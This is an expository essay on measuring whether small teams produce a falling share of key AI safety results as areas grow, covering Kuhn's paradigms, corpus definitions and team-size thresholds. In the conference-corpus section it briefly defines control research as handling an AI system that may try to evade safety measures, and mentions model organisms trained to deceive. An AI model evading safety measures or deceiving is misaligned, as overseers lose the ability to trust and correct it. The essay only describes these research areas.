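# Measuring the small-team share of key AI safety results as research areas grow

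## Why small teams might lose their advantage as a field grows

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing unintended or serious harm. Its areas include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Some researchers believe that small teams do best while an area is young and lose this advantage as the area grows.

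A funder who believes that small teams lose their advantage as a field grows would back many small groups in a new area and large, well-equipped organisations in an established one. The same belief would affect a researcher's choice between a two-person project and a place in a big laboratory. By one estimate, technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, counting only staff at organisations that the estimator had identified.

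If the belief is right, small teams should produce a falling share of the important published results as a field grows. The small-team share is the number of key results from small teams divided by the number of all key results in the same period. A key result is a paper or post that counts as important under a stated method. A small team is one with no more than a stated number of listed authors, and that number differs between studies. A corpus is the set of papers and posts that a study counts. A citation is a reference from a later work to an earlier one, and researchers often use the number of citations as a measure of influence.

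### Fields with and without agreed methods

The reasoning behind the belief goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" to mean a concrete achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. Members of a field with a paradigm agree on which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like, and Kuhn called their work normal science. He compared it to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that someone doing a crossword expects a reasonable chance of success by familiar methods.

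In a field that has no paradigm, researchers still disagree about the fundamentals. Before Newton, several schools disagreed about what light was, and each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn's fuller example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as leading experimenters. Some experimenters thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion was a side effect. Others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, and their attempts to bottle it led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade others to accept his theory. Electricians then largely stopped arguing about fundamentals, built special equipment and studied a narrower set of phenomena in much greater depth.

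Researchers often describe AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, defines the term as having no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail says alignment researchers do agree on a cluster of problems, and it places the field somewhat ahead of optics before Newton.

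One critic in AI safety doubts that the label "normal science" is useful, arguing that Kuhn's ideas have no clear empirical support beyond his historical case studies. The critic asks for a study that measures normal science in modern fields. Without such a measure, nobody can date when a field like interpretability became a normal science, so researchers have to use growth in the number of papers or people as a stand-in.

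### From shared methods to larger teams

Kuhn's distinction concerns agreement, and the step from agreement to team size is a further inference. It runs roughly as follows.

While a field lacks agreed concepts, the main task is to find them. That task is hard to divide, because nobody yet knows what the parts are and changing one definition alters everything that depends on it. Two people can revise their shared concepts in an afternoon, but twenty must first agree on a set, and in a field of competing schools they may never do so. Once the field does agree, people can work on its open problems separately. One group can collect data while another builds instruments, and their findings can be combined because both groups mean the same things by the same words. Adding people then produces more results, and expensive equipment becomes worth buying. Small teams can therefore lose their advantage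 without getting any worse, because large teams can now divide the work.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, put the underlying point in economic terms. Two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery, so doubling the researchers speeds up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results. Effective research effort is then whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs *R* (people, equipment, computing power) or the capacity *P* to use them in parallel:

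*E* = min(*R*, *P*)

In this model, a young field has a low *P*, so hiring more researchers achieves little. But Trammell also thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than a shortage of *P*, which is evidence against assuming that large teams are generally at a disadvantage. The model also applies to AI researchers. Copies of one AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could raise *P* sharply, though not without limit.

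Large citation studies give this inference some support. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that small teams tend to open new directions and large teams to develop existing ones. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, linked team size to a field's age by fitting a common rise-and-fall curve to 72 fields, using about 1.45 million preprints posted up to 2018. Papers had about 2 authors on average during a field's creation (the first 2.5 percent of the curve) and about 4.5 during its late decay (the last 16 percent). Citations per paper were highest in the adoption stage, before the field reached its peak.

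This loosely fits the hypothesis. Teams were growing throughout science in the same years, so a field's late papers may have larger teams because they are more recent, not because the field is older. Singh and colleagues compared each stage with a random reshuffling of papers within the field, which cannot separate these two effects. Their citation figures are also averages over all the papers in a stage, so they do not show whether the influential early papers came from the smaller teams.

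### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Within AI safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has argued that the most important alignment work is hard to divide among researchers. He based this partly on experience, reporting that he had tried several ways of getting researchers to "stack" and failed each time. Researchers stack when several people capable of leading research all lead it in the same direction, which shortens the serial time (the time that must pass because one step has to wait for another).

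The other part is a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people to a piece doesn't shorten it. The whole project therefore takes 25 years even with unlimited staff, and four people could do the work that determines its length.

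The numbers are only illustrative, and how strongly the model supports the argument depends on which real work is parallel and which is serial. Soares classed observing how current systems behave as more parallel, and work that needs new concepts for thinking about minds as more serial. In the worst case, conceptual work might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who learned the half-finished ideas young enough to replace those ideas with better ones.

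One commenter pointed to interpretability and scalable oversight, where multiple groups were already working and had grown substantially over a couple of years. The commenter expected better AI systems to make the risks clearer and let researchers test theoretical approaches by experiment, which should both enlarge the field and make its work easier to divide. The commenter also suggested that if a researcher spends years failing to recruit anyone to a direction, the direction might be unproductive. Another commenter thought it too strict to expect a team four times as large to finish in a quarter of the time, since that rarely happens in any complex project, including those outside alignment.

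The two sides agree on more of the facts than it first appears. Soares accepted that a large army of people with good transparency tools could learn a great deal about an artificial mind. They disagree about whether that kind of work is the bottleneck and, as conceded in the reply, about how valuable these directions are. Counting papers cannot settle this, because counting much-cited interpretability papers as key results already assumes one side's answer.

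Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, took this worry further and called the hope that alignment would become paradigmatic "basically dead". Wentworth blames selection. A newcomer who takes on a hard problem makes no visible progress and leaves, while one who picks an easy problem has results to show and keeps their funding. The field could then grow and come to look like a normal science without making progress on its central problems. One reviewer of the essay held that much of this supposed avoidance is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another found the diagnosis insightful but thought that good work can also come from following one's curiosity.

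A field can grow without its teams getting bigger. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued for pursuing more alignment projects at once while keeping each organisation small, because an organisation that outgrows its research managers dilutes its vision. Kidd described research leads as scarce, and engineers and other contributors as comparatively easy to train or hire. A field that followed this advice would gain many small teams as it grew, and the small-team share might hardly change.

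### Teams have grown across all of science

Any fall in the small-team share of AI safety results would come amid a much older trend toward larger research teams. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analyzed 19.9 million papers, spanning five decades, and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent.

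Team papers also gained influence relative to solo papers. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s a solo author was more likely than a team to write the most heavily cited papers, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Self-citation explains little of the teams' advantage, since removing self-citations lowered it by only about 5 to 10 percent.

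Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, though, counted any paper with two or more authors as team work. Their figures therefore show solo authorship declining but don't show whether teams of three do better than teams of thirty. In the national data of *The dominance of big teams in China's scientific output* (2020), the percentage of papers with four or fewer authors also falls over the years, most steeply in China.

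One of the 2007 findings fits the hypothesis especially poorly. Teamwork grew nearly as fast in fields where the number of researchers had risen slowly. So something other than a field's own growth was making teams larger, and it would probably do the same in AI safety, whether or not small teams were losing any advantage there.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The prediction to test is that the small-team share of key results falls as a research area within AI safety grows. Kuhn's distinction suggests, more specifically, that the share should fall more in areas where researchers now share methods than in areas where they still argue about concepts. It may therefore fall more in interpretability than in the theory of agents.

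People who say that small teams are losing their advantage may instead mean that small teams produce fewer key results than they used to, or fewer per person. One of these claims can be true when another is false, as some invented figures show.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Key results, all teams | 10 | 40 |
| Key results, small teams | 8 | 16 |
| Researchers in small teams | 40 | 200 |
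| Small-team share of key results | 80% | 40% |
| Key results per small-team researcher | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Here small teams produce twice as many key results as before, but their share halves and their output per person falls by more than half. The falling share would not prove that large teams had become the better investment. If the other 24 key results of the later period came from 600 researchers in large teams, those researchers produced 0.04 each, half the rate in small teams. The share can also fall merely because small teams write a smaller share of all papers. The representation ratio (the small-team share of key results divided by the small-team share of all papers) is meant to correct for this.

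The claim about output per person is easy to test with the wrong measure. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that fields with more authors produced very slightly more papers per author. With the study's exponent of 1.091, a field with twice as many authors has about 2.13 times as many papers. But papers per author instance, which counts a person again for every paper they sign, went down. This measure is one divided by the average team size, so it drops whenever teams get bigger, even if every researcher is as productive as before. A test of output per person has to count distinct people and account for how much of their time each gave to the work.

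## Which papers count as AI safety research

The small-team share depends on which papers count as AI safety research. No journal or subject category defines the field, so each group that has measured it has used its own definition.

Suppose a corpus contains two kinds of work. A fraction *w* of its key results are conceptual papers, and the rest are experimental ones. The small-team share *S* is then a weighted average of the shares within each kind:

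*S* = *w* × *S*(conceptual) + (1 − *w*) × *S*(experimental)

Suppose, using invented figures, that small teams wrote 80 percent of the conceptual key results and 30 percent of the experimental ones. The small-team share is 55 percent in a corpus split evenly between the two kinds, but 35 percent in a corpus where only a tenth of the key results are conceptual. The share would also fall from 55 to 35 percent if the conceptual fraction of key results dropped from a half to a tenth over the years, even if small teams kept writing the same percentage of each kind.

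The boundary also affects which results count as key when a study picks them by rank, such as the most-cited tenth of each year's papers. Adding a neighbouring area with many citations raises the number of citations every other paper needs to qualify. A two-person alignment paper can drop off the list just because the corpus now includes work on image classifiers.

### Clusters of papers that cite each other

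Toner and Acharya (2022) built the corpus for *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* from a map of science made by their employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The map groups a very large collection of scholarly papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. Toner and Acharya searched it for three areas: interpretability, robustness (keeping AI systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people instead of giving it a fixed one).

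Toner and Acharya began with keywords from three overviews of the field, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common throughout machine learning. An automatic filter kept the 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5 percent contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to concern safety. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of randomly chosen papers from those clusters and dropped every cluster in which less than 40 percent looked relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

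One of the eight clusters holds 4,406 papers, 29 percent of the corpus, nearly all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The three reward-learning clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact. Toner and Acharya thought that much of this work was done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Robustness and reward learning together make up two-thirds of the corpus, so the small-team share for the whole corpus would be a poor guide to how people work on other topics, such as the theory of agents.

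Toner and Acharya presented the work as exploratory. They estimated that the share of relevant papers ranged from 62 to 96 percent across clusters, which implies about 2,500 irrelevant papers in all. They gave two different estimates for one reward-learning cluster, 81 percent and 56 percent. They also expected that the clusters they had excluded contained many relevant papers.

Some of the excluded work probably came from small teams. Toner and Acharya found a further cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, including philosophical work on safety. They judged about 41 percent of it relevant but left it out of the eight clusters because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. Three of its four most-cited works are books by single authors.

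Clustering also favours areas that have already grown. The smallest of the 13 shortlisted clusters had 339 papers. An area with 30 papers is unlikely to get its own cluster, and its papers will probably be scattered among larger ones. If small teams do best in young areas, this method tends to miss the papers that would show this.

CSET's map draws on databases of scholarly publications, so it largely misses posts on forums such as LessWrong, as well as workshop papers and reports that never appeared in a journal or on a preprint server. These often come from small teams. The map also misses papers that companies publish only on their own websites, some of which have long author lists, and research that companies don't publish at all.

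The exercise is hard to repeat for later years because the clusters shift as new papers cite old ones. A major update in August 2021 replaced the eight clusters before the brief came out, though Toner and Acharya list the closest match for each. Measuring a trend this way would require assigning every year's papers using a single version of the map.

### A classifier trained on a broad definition

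The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research, found no accepted definition of AI safety research when it set out to label individual papers, so it wrote its own. Under this deliberately broad definition, research counts if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job under real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. This covers alignment, robustness and explainability, but also the testing of deployed systems, the training of users and bias in training data.

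The exclusions matter more for small teams. ETO leaves out research agendas, and it treats a paper as less likely to count if it is about public policy or if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. According to Kuhn, reframing problems is much of what researchers do in a field without agreed methods. If small teams have an advantage in this work, a corpus built on ETO's definition will lack many of the papers that would show it.

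ETO's staff applied the definition by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelling each one relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same written definition, and their labels matched the staff's 75 percent of the time.

ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of articles describes the next steps. The team added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 rules, most of which checked for particular words, venues or years of publication. It combined the rules to give each article a "weak" label, which takes less work than a human judgement but is less reliable. The team then trained a classifier on the weak labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in the collection.

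According to human labels, 73 percent of the articles the classifier flagged were safety research, and the classifier found 80 percent of the safety articles. The 73 percent figure may be too high for the whole collection, because ETO drew some of its test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common. Safety papers make up only about 2 percent of all AI research.

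Results wrongly flagged as safety research can hide part of a decline in the small-team share. Suppose the share falls from 60 to 40 percent among genuine safety results but stays at 30 percent among wrongly flagged ones. If 27 percent of the results are wrongly flagged, the measured share falls only from about 52 to 37 percent, which understates the decline by roughly a quarter.

False positives can also create a decline in the small-team share that is unrelated to safety research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the average number of authors per paper rose in all five subfields of AI. Papers wrongly counted as safety research would bring that trend into the safety corpus.

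Another hazard is that ETO's data change between releases. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023. The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019–2024 and include 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation. ETO gives that as 21 percent of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles.

The American share was 30 percent in the previous release and 40 percent in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017–2022. Thirty percent of 45,000 articles is 13,500. That number should have risen when the period moved forward by one year, because American output was growing, but it fell. A likely cause is the improved data on authors' affiliations that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes. A small-team share calculated from successive releases could change for similar reasons, so the data for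 all years should come from one release.

Neither CSET nor ETO breaks its results down by team size. Toner and Acharya group theirs by region, and ETO groups its results by country, organisation and company. ETO's Research Almanac, the dashboard that shows these figures, counts a paper once for every country with at least one author, according to its *Documentation*. A paper by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo therefore adds the same amount to the country totals as a paper by 30 people in those two places.

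ETO's collection has gaps similar to CSET's. It draws on five databases of scholarly work, so it misses forum posts, many reports, and papers that appear only on company websites. ETO says it cannot know how much military and commercial research never becomes public. It also warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete, which makes the end of any trend unreliable.

### Conference papers read by a language model

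A narrower corpus from 2026 draws on the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026. Its compilers had a language model read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 areas and scored how central safety was to the paper.

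| Area | Papers | Area | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
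| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The mix of topics here differs greatly from the mix in the other two corpora. Adversarial robustness makes up 13 percent of these papers, while the adversarial-examples cluster alone makes up more than twice that share of Toner and Acharya's corpus. ETO would normally count a paper on biased training data as safety research, but here it would fall under ethics and fairness. The three corpora could therefore give different small-team shares even if they all recorded every author correctly.

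The mix of research areas also changes over time. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. If papers in the two areas tend to have different numbers of authors, this shift will change the small-team share for the whole corpus even if team sizes within each area stay the same. Calculating the share separately for each area avoids the problem, but the smallest areas have too few papers for this.

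Two of those small areas, control and model organisms, are particularly relevant. Control research looks for ways to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to evade safety measures. Model organisms are models that researchers train to show a fault, such as deception, so they can study it. The conference corpus has only nine papers on control and five on model organisms.

The conference corpus has few papers labelled as control, but Arb Research's hand-compiled *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 22 papers on control in its section *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. Labelling may explain part of the difference, because the language model gave each conference paper only one area and may have put some control papers under monitoring or safeguards. Even so, the conference corpus has almost no evidence about control or model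 organisms, both young areas where small teams should do well under the hypothesis.

The compilers acknowledge that they miss workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that much safety research takes these forms. They also miss papers that the conferences rejected. A researcher working alone may never submit to a conference. The corpus also lacks some work by large teams, because companies post some technical reports on their own websites without submitting them to conferences, and leave other research unpublished.

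### Work outside the indexes

All three corpora therefore miss work at both ends of the range of team sizes. Leaving out forum posts and workshop papers, which tend to have few authors, should lower the measured small-team share, while leaving out company research should raise it if company papers tend to have more authors. A researcher could check whether they do by applying the method of *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) to published safety papers. That study counted authors per AI preprint separately for academic, industry and mixed papers.

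In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, to compare safety research at five AI companies and six American universities. OpenAlex omits papers that appear only on company websites, and they found nothing in it from Anthropic. They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from Meta's.

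Even then, their data included only an earlier version of OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", with no citation count. The paper has more than ten authors and had about 13,000 citations, so a study that ranked papers by citations using those data would have missed one of the best-known large-team results in the field.

These two gaps would cancel out only if they were the same size, and changes in their sizes can distort a trend. Research in an area might first appear on forums and move to conferences as the area grows. By then, companies might have joined in and be publishing some of their results only on their own websites. The invented figures below use the same totals as the earlier example, in which the true small-team share falls from 80 to 40 percent.

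| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed key results, small teams | 2 | 12 |
| Indexed key results, large teams | 2 | 18 |
| Forum posts, all from small teams | 6 | 4 |
| Papers only on company websites, all from large teams | 0 | 6 |
| True small-team share | 80% | 40% |
| Share in the indexed papers alone | 50% | 40% |

Someone using only the indexed papers would see a fall of 10 percentage points instead of 40. Companies that stop publishing could hide a decline in the small-team share in the same way, because large-team results would disappear from the record. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they tracked published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

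The measured small-team share could also fall without any change in who was doing the important work. This would happen if small teams moved from conferences back to forums, or if an index began to cover company websites.

Some corpora include unindexed work. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI) was meant to be complete only for traditionally formatted research by safety organisations in 2016–2020, about 360 items. It also contains a deliberately incomplete selection of about 570 other items, including blog posts, older work and research from elsewhere. Because the coverage is uneven, the proportion of blog posts in the database is a poor guide to their proportion in the field.

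*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as safety research. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. The author warns that the database favours work close to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else that isn't on the preprint server arXiv.

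A reader suggested adding papers from Distill, an online journal, and from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research. The author had found most of the Transformer Circuits papers through their arXiv copies but had missed two, and appeared to have no papers from Distill.

Compiling a list by hand doesn't fully solve the problem either. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work but concedes that it mostly captured problems people can already write papers about.

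### Counting authors with public labels

Nobody at CSET or ETO has published a small-team share, but anyone could calculate one from public data. ETO can't release its full collection of articles because some of it comes from commercial providers, but it does release its labels. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free table, updated monthly, with a row for every work in OpenAlex. Each row has the work's OpenAlex identifier and a set of labels, including "is_ai_safety", which is true or false, or blank if ETO did not run the safety classifier on the work.

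The table doesn't list authors, but OpenAlex does. A researcher would look up each identifier marked true in OpenAlex and count the authors listed. The small-team share of all papers in a year is the number of papers with author counts at or below the chosen threshold, divided by the number with a known author list. This share is the denominator of the representation ratio. The numerator is the same share among key results only, so calculating it requires a way to judge importance.

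In ETO's own collection, 21 percent of articles list no author, and treating these records as solo papers would inflate the small-team share. A preprint and its conference version may be separate records, which the researcher would have to merge to avoid counting the work twice. The safety label doesn't distinguish between research areas, so the researcher would have to classify the papers further to test whether the share falls more in interpretability than in the theory of agents. The conference project's public instructions to its language model could be a starting point.

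Counting authors is routine. Strauss and colleagues do it to divide credit between institutions, so a four-author paper with two authors from OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Measuring how much of a trend comes from the makeup of the corpus is harder, but a recent study of single-author papers offers a method.

*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) used OpenAlex's full catalogue of more than 300 million works and repeated the main analysis on four versions of the catalogue, including one limited to peer-reviewed papers and one limited to preprints. In all four, the long decline in the share of solo papers slowed or reversed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

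Matsui then kept only the journals and other venues that OpenAlex had covered continuously from 2018 to 2024. Across all fields, the decline in peer-reviewed solo papers still slowed sharply in these venues but no longer reversed. In engineering, the change in the yearly trend shrank by about three-quarters, from 2.47 to 0.65 percentage points.

A study of AI safety could run the same checks by calculating the share from ETO's labels, then from a fixed set of conferences, and again with forum posts and company papers added. It should also have people read separate random samples of the flagged small-team and large-team papers from each period. If the classifier's error rate differs between the two groups or changes over time, the researcher can correct the share before interpreting any decline.

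## What counts as a small team

Classifying papers as the work of small or large teams requires a measure of team size. The usual measure is the number of listed authors, which OpenAlex and similar catalogues record. But an author list can include someone who helped for a day and omit someone who worked for months. A researcher could instead count the core contributors, the standing research group behind the paper, or the whole organisation, or combine the number of people with the computing power they used.

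The best unit depends on why small teams would have an advantage. If a few people do well because they can agree on new concepts quickly, the count should cover the people who had to agree. If large teams catch up because they can afford bigger experiments, the organisation and its computers matter more.

### Listed authors and core contributors

The choice of unit changes the result for only some well-known kinds of safety paper. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how a trained model could come to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described training a chatbot to be harmless using feedback from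 an AI system that applied a short list of written principles.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a framework for AI systems with safety guarantees (*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024). The last example comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues looked for the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect what follows (*Thought Anchors*, 2025).

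| Paper | Listed authors | Core contributors | Small at five or fewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | 3 | At most 3 | Yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 5 | At most 5 | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | 51 | 5 | Only by core contributors |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | 17 | 2 or 8 | Only if the core is 2 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 4 | 2 first authors | Yes |

The chatbot paper by Bai and colleagues has 51 authors, who did very different amounts of the research. Its contribution statement credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, who discussed them with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Bai designed and ran most of the experiments, Sandipan Kundu worked on the harmlessness scores, and Bai and Kaplan drafted the paper. Most of the other people in the statement trained the underlying models, wrote the software or ran the computers. If small teams do well because a few people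 can agree on an idea quickly, this result looks like small-team work done inside a large organisation.

The author list is also imprecise. The contribution statement credits Jennifer Zhou with work on data, but Zhou is not one of the 51 authors. Three of the listed authors also appear in the acknowledgements.

The number of core contributors is closer to what the hypothesis is about, but it is harder to determine. Dalrymple and colleagues name two lead authors, six core authors and nine contributing authors, so the core could be two people or eight. Either count leaves out the two people who coordinated the project, who are listed as contributing authors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts its authors into a lead, organisers, major contributors, minor contributors and advisors, in rough order of how much they did, but someone still has to decide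 which of these groups belong to the core.

Contribution statements could also create a false trend. Suppose a study counts core contributors where a paper names them and all listed authors where it doesn't. If contribution statements become more common, teams will seem to shrink, and the small-team share will rise even if team sizes haven't changed. A study that uses core contributors should leave out papers without a statement, or have people estimate the number of core contributors for every paper by the same rule.

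### Groups, organisations and computing power

A standing research group is people who work together from one paper to the next. Members may shape a result without being listed as authors. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, thanked 13 people by name for comments on earlier versions, more than twice the number of authors. No catalogue records standing groups, and a laboratory's current website won't show who belonged to it five years ago.

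Past co-authorship is a rough proxy for how many colleagues a team works with. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how many different people each paper's first author had published with in the previous three years. They used the count as a control in a study of AI-assisted writing, but it could also distinguish a paper by two isolated researchers from one by two members of a large laboratory. It would miss colleagues who talk often but never publish together.

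Counting by organisation would classify the debate paper as large-organisation work, since all three of its authors were at OpenAI. That may be right for a funder choosing between a company-sized laboratory and a small nonprofit, but it is little help in judging whether three people can still produce a key result. Counting by organisation works even less well for universities, because readers can learn almost nothing about a project from the size of its university.

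Fellowship papers often don't belong to a single organisation. The first page of *Thought Anchors* lists Duke University for one first author, Aiphabet for the other, and no employer for the two senior authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Assigning the paper to organisations from that page alone would miss both the fellowship and the senior authors' employers.

Papers with similar numbers of authors can require very different amounts of computing power. The only experiment in the debate paper used images of handwritten digits. Two AI agents took turns revealing pixels to a simple classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Bai and colleagues needed a research cluster for their main experiments, which used models with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Paid workers recruited through three outside companies also supplied most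 of their data. Even if only five people did the central research, they could not have produced the result without those resources.

In a study of thousands of papers, the number of listed authors is the only practical main measure of team size. There are far fewer key results, so a researcher can check by hand how many of those with long author lists were mainly the work of a small core team. Team size must be measured the same way in the numerator and denominator of the representation ratio, so the researcher would also have to check a random sample of ordinary papers.

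### Fixed and relative thresholds

Once each paper has a team size, the study needs a cut-off for small teams. This can be a fixed threshold, such as five authors, or a relative one that moves with the field, such as counting the smallest third of each year's teams as small.

The difference matters because typical teams have grown. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, compared papers posted on arXiv in 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The average number of authors per paper rose by 87 percent in "broad AI" (their name for eight AI-related categories), 55 percent in physics and 25 percent in mathematics. In computer science as a whole, it rose from 2.64 to 4.75. A five-author computer science paper therefore had nearly twice the average number of authors in 2010–2012 and about the average number in 2023–2025.

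Some invented figures show how the two kinds of threshold can then disagree. Each period has 90 papers, 30 of them key results.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with 1–2 authors | 30 | 10 |
| Papers with 3–5 authors | 30 | 20 |
| Papers with 6 or more authors | 30 | 60 |
| Key results with 1–2 authors | 6 | 4 |
| Key results with 3–5 authors | 14 | 8 |
| Key results with 6 or more authors | 10 | 18 |
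| Small-team share, five or fewer authors | 67% | 40% |
| Small-team share, smallest third of teams | 20% | 40% |

The small-team share falls from 67 to 40 percent with the fixed threshold but doubles with the relative one. The relative threshold counts the third of papers with the fewest authors as small-team papers. These have one or two authors in the early period and up to five in the later period, so the relative measure compares different kinds of team.

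The representation ratio resolves the disagreement in this example. Papers with five or fewer authors fell from two-thirds of all papers to one-third, so their ratio rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The ratio for the smallest third rose from 0.6 to 1.2. By either threshold, small teams became more likely to produce a key result per paper. The two ratios won't always move together, so a study should report both.

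The fixed threshold fits the argument about coordination better, because how easily two people can agree doesn't depend on the size of competing teams. A relative threshold is better for testing whether teams do better when they are smaller than their rivals. It also needs a rule for ties. If 25 percent of a year's papers have one or two authors and 45 percent have three or fewer, no cutoff gives exactly a third. The study could include all the three-author papers, exclude them all, or give each one a weight of about 0.42.

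Any single threshold for team size is somewhat arbitrary. At a threshold of four authors, Hubinger and colleagues would count as a large team. A decline that appears at a threshold of five but not at three or eight would be weak evidence, so researchers should fix the threshold in advance and also report results at nearby values.

A few very long author lists can raise the average team size even when most teams are small. For example, nine papers with three authors each and one with 51 have an average of 7.8 authors. The full distribution of team sizes would show whether the 87 percent rise in the broad AI average came from ordinary teams growing, a few very long author lists, or both.

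### Fractional counting

Studies of team size often also report credit per author, and the results can depend on how credit is counted. Whole counting gives every author of a paper one credit, while fractional counting splits one credit equally, so each of *n* authors receives 1/*n*.

Suppose Ana and Ben write one paper, and Ana writes another with nine other people. With whole counting, Ana gets two credits, and Ben and the nine others get one each. The two papers therefore produce 12 credits, ten of them from the larger team's paper. With fractional counting, Ana gets 0.6 (a half plus a tenth), Ben gets 0.5 and the nine others get 0.1 each. The total is two credits, one for each paper.

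The small-team share counts each result once, as fractional counting does. Counting author appearances instead would give the larger team in this example 83 percent of the credit, though it wrote half of the papers.

Fractional counting also explains how researchers can appear to become both more and less productive. Li and colleagues write the relation as

*Q* = *W* / *n*

where *Q* is the average fractional output per author, *W* is the average number of papers each author appears on, and *n* is the average team size. In computer science on arXiv, *W* rose from 1.54 to 2.36 papers a year, but *n* rose faster, so *Q* fell from 0.58 to 0.50. Authors signed more papers and received less credit in total. Nearly all the growth in papers came from growth in the number of people publishing.

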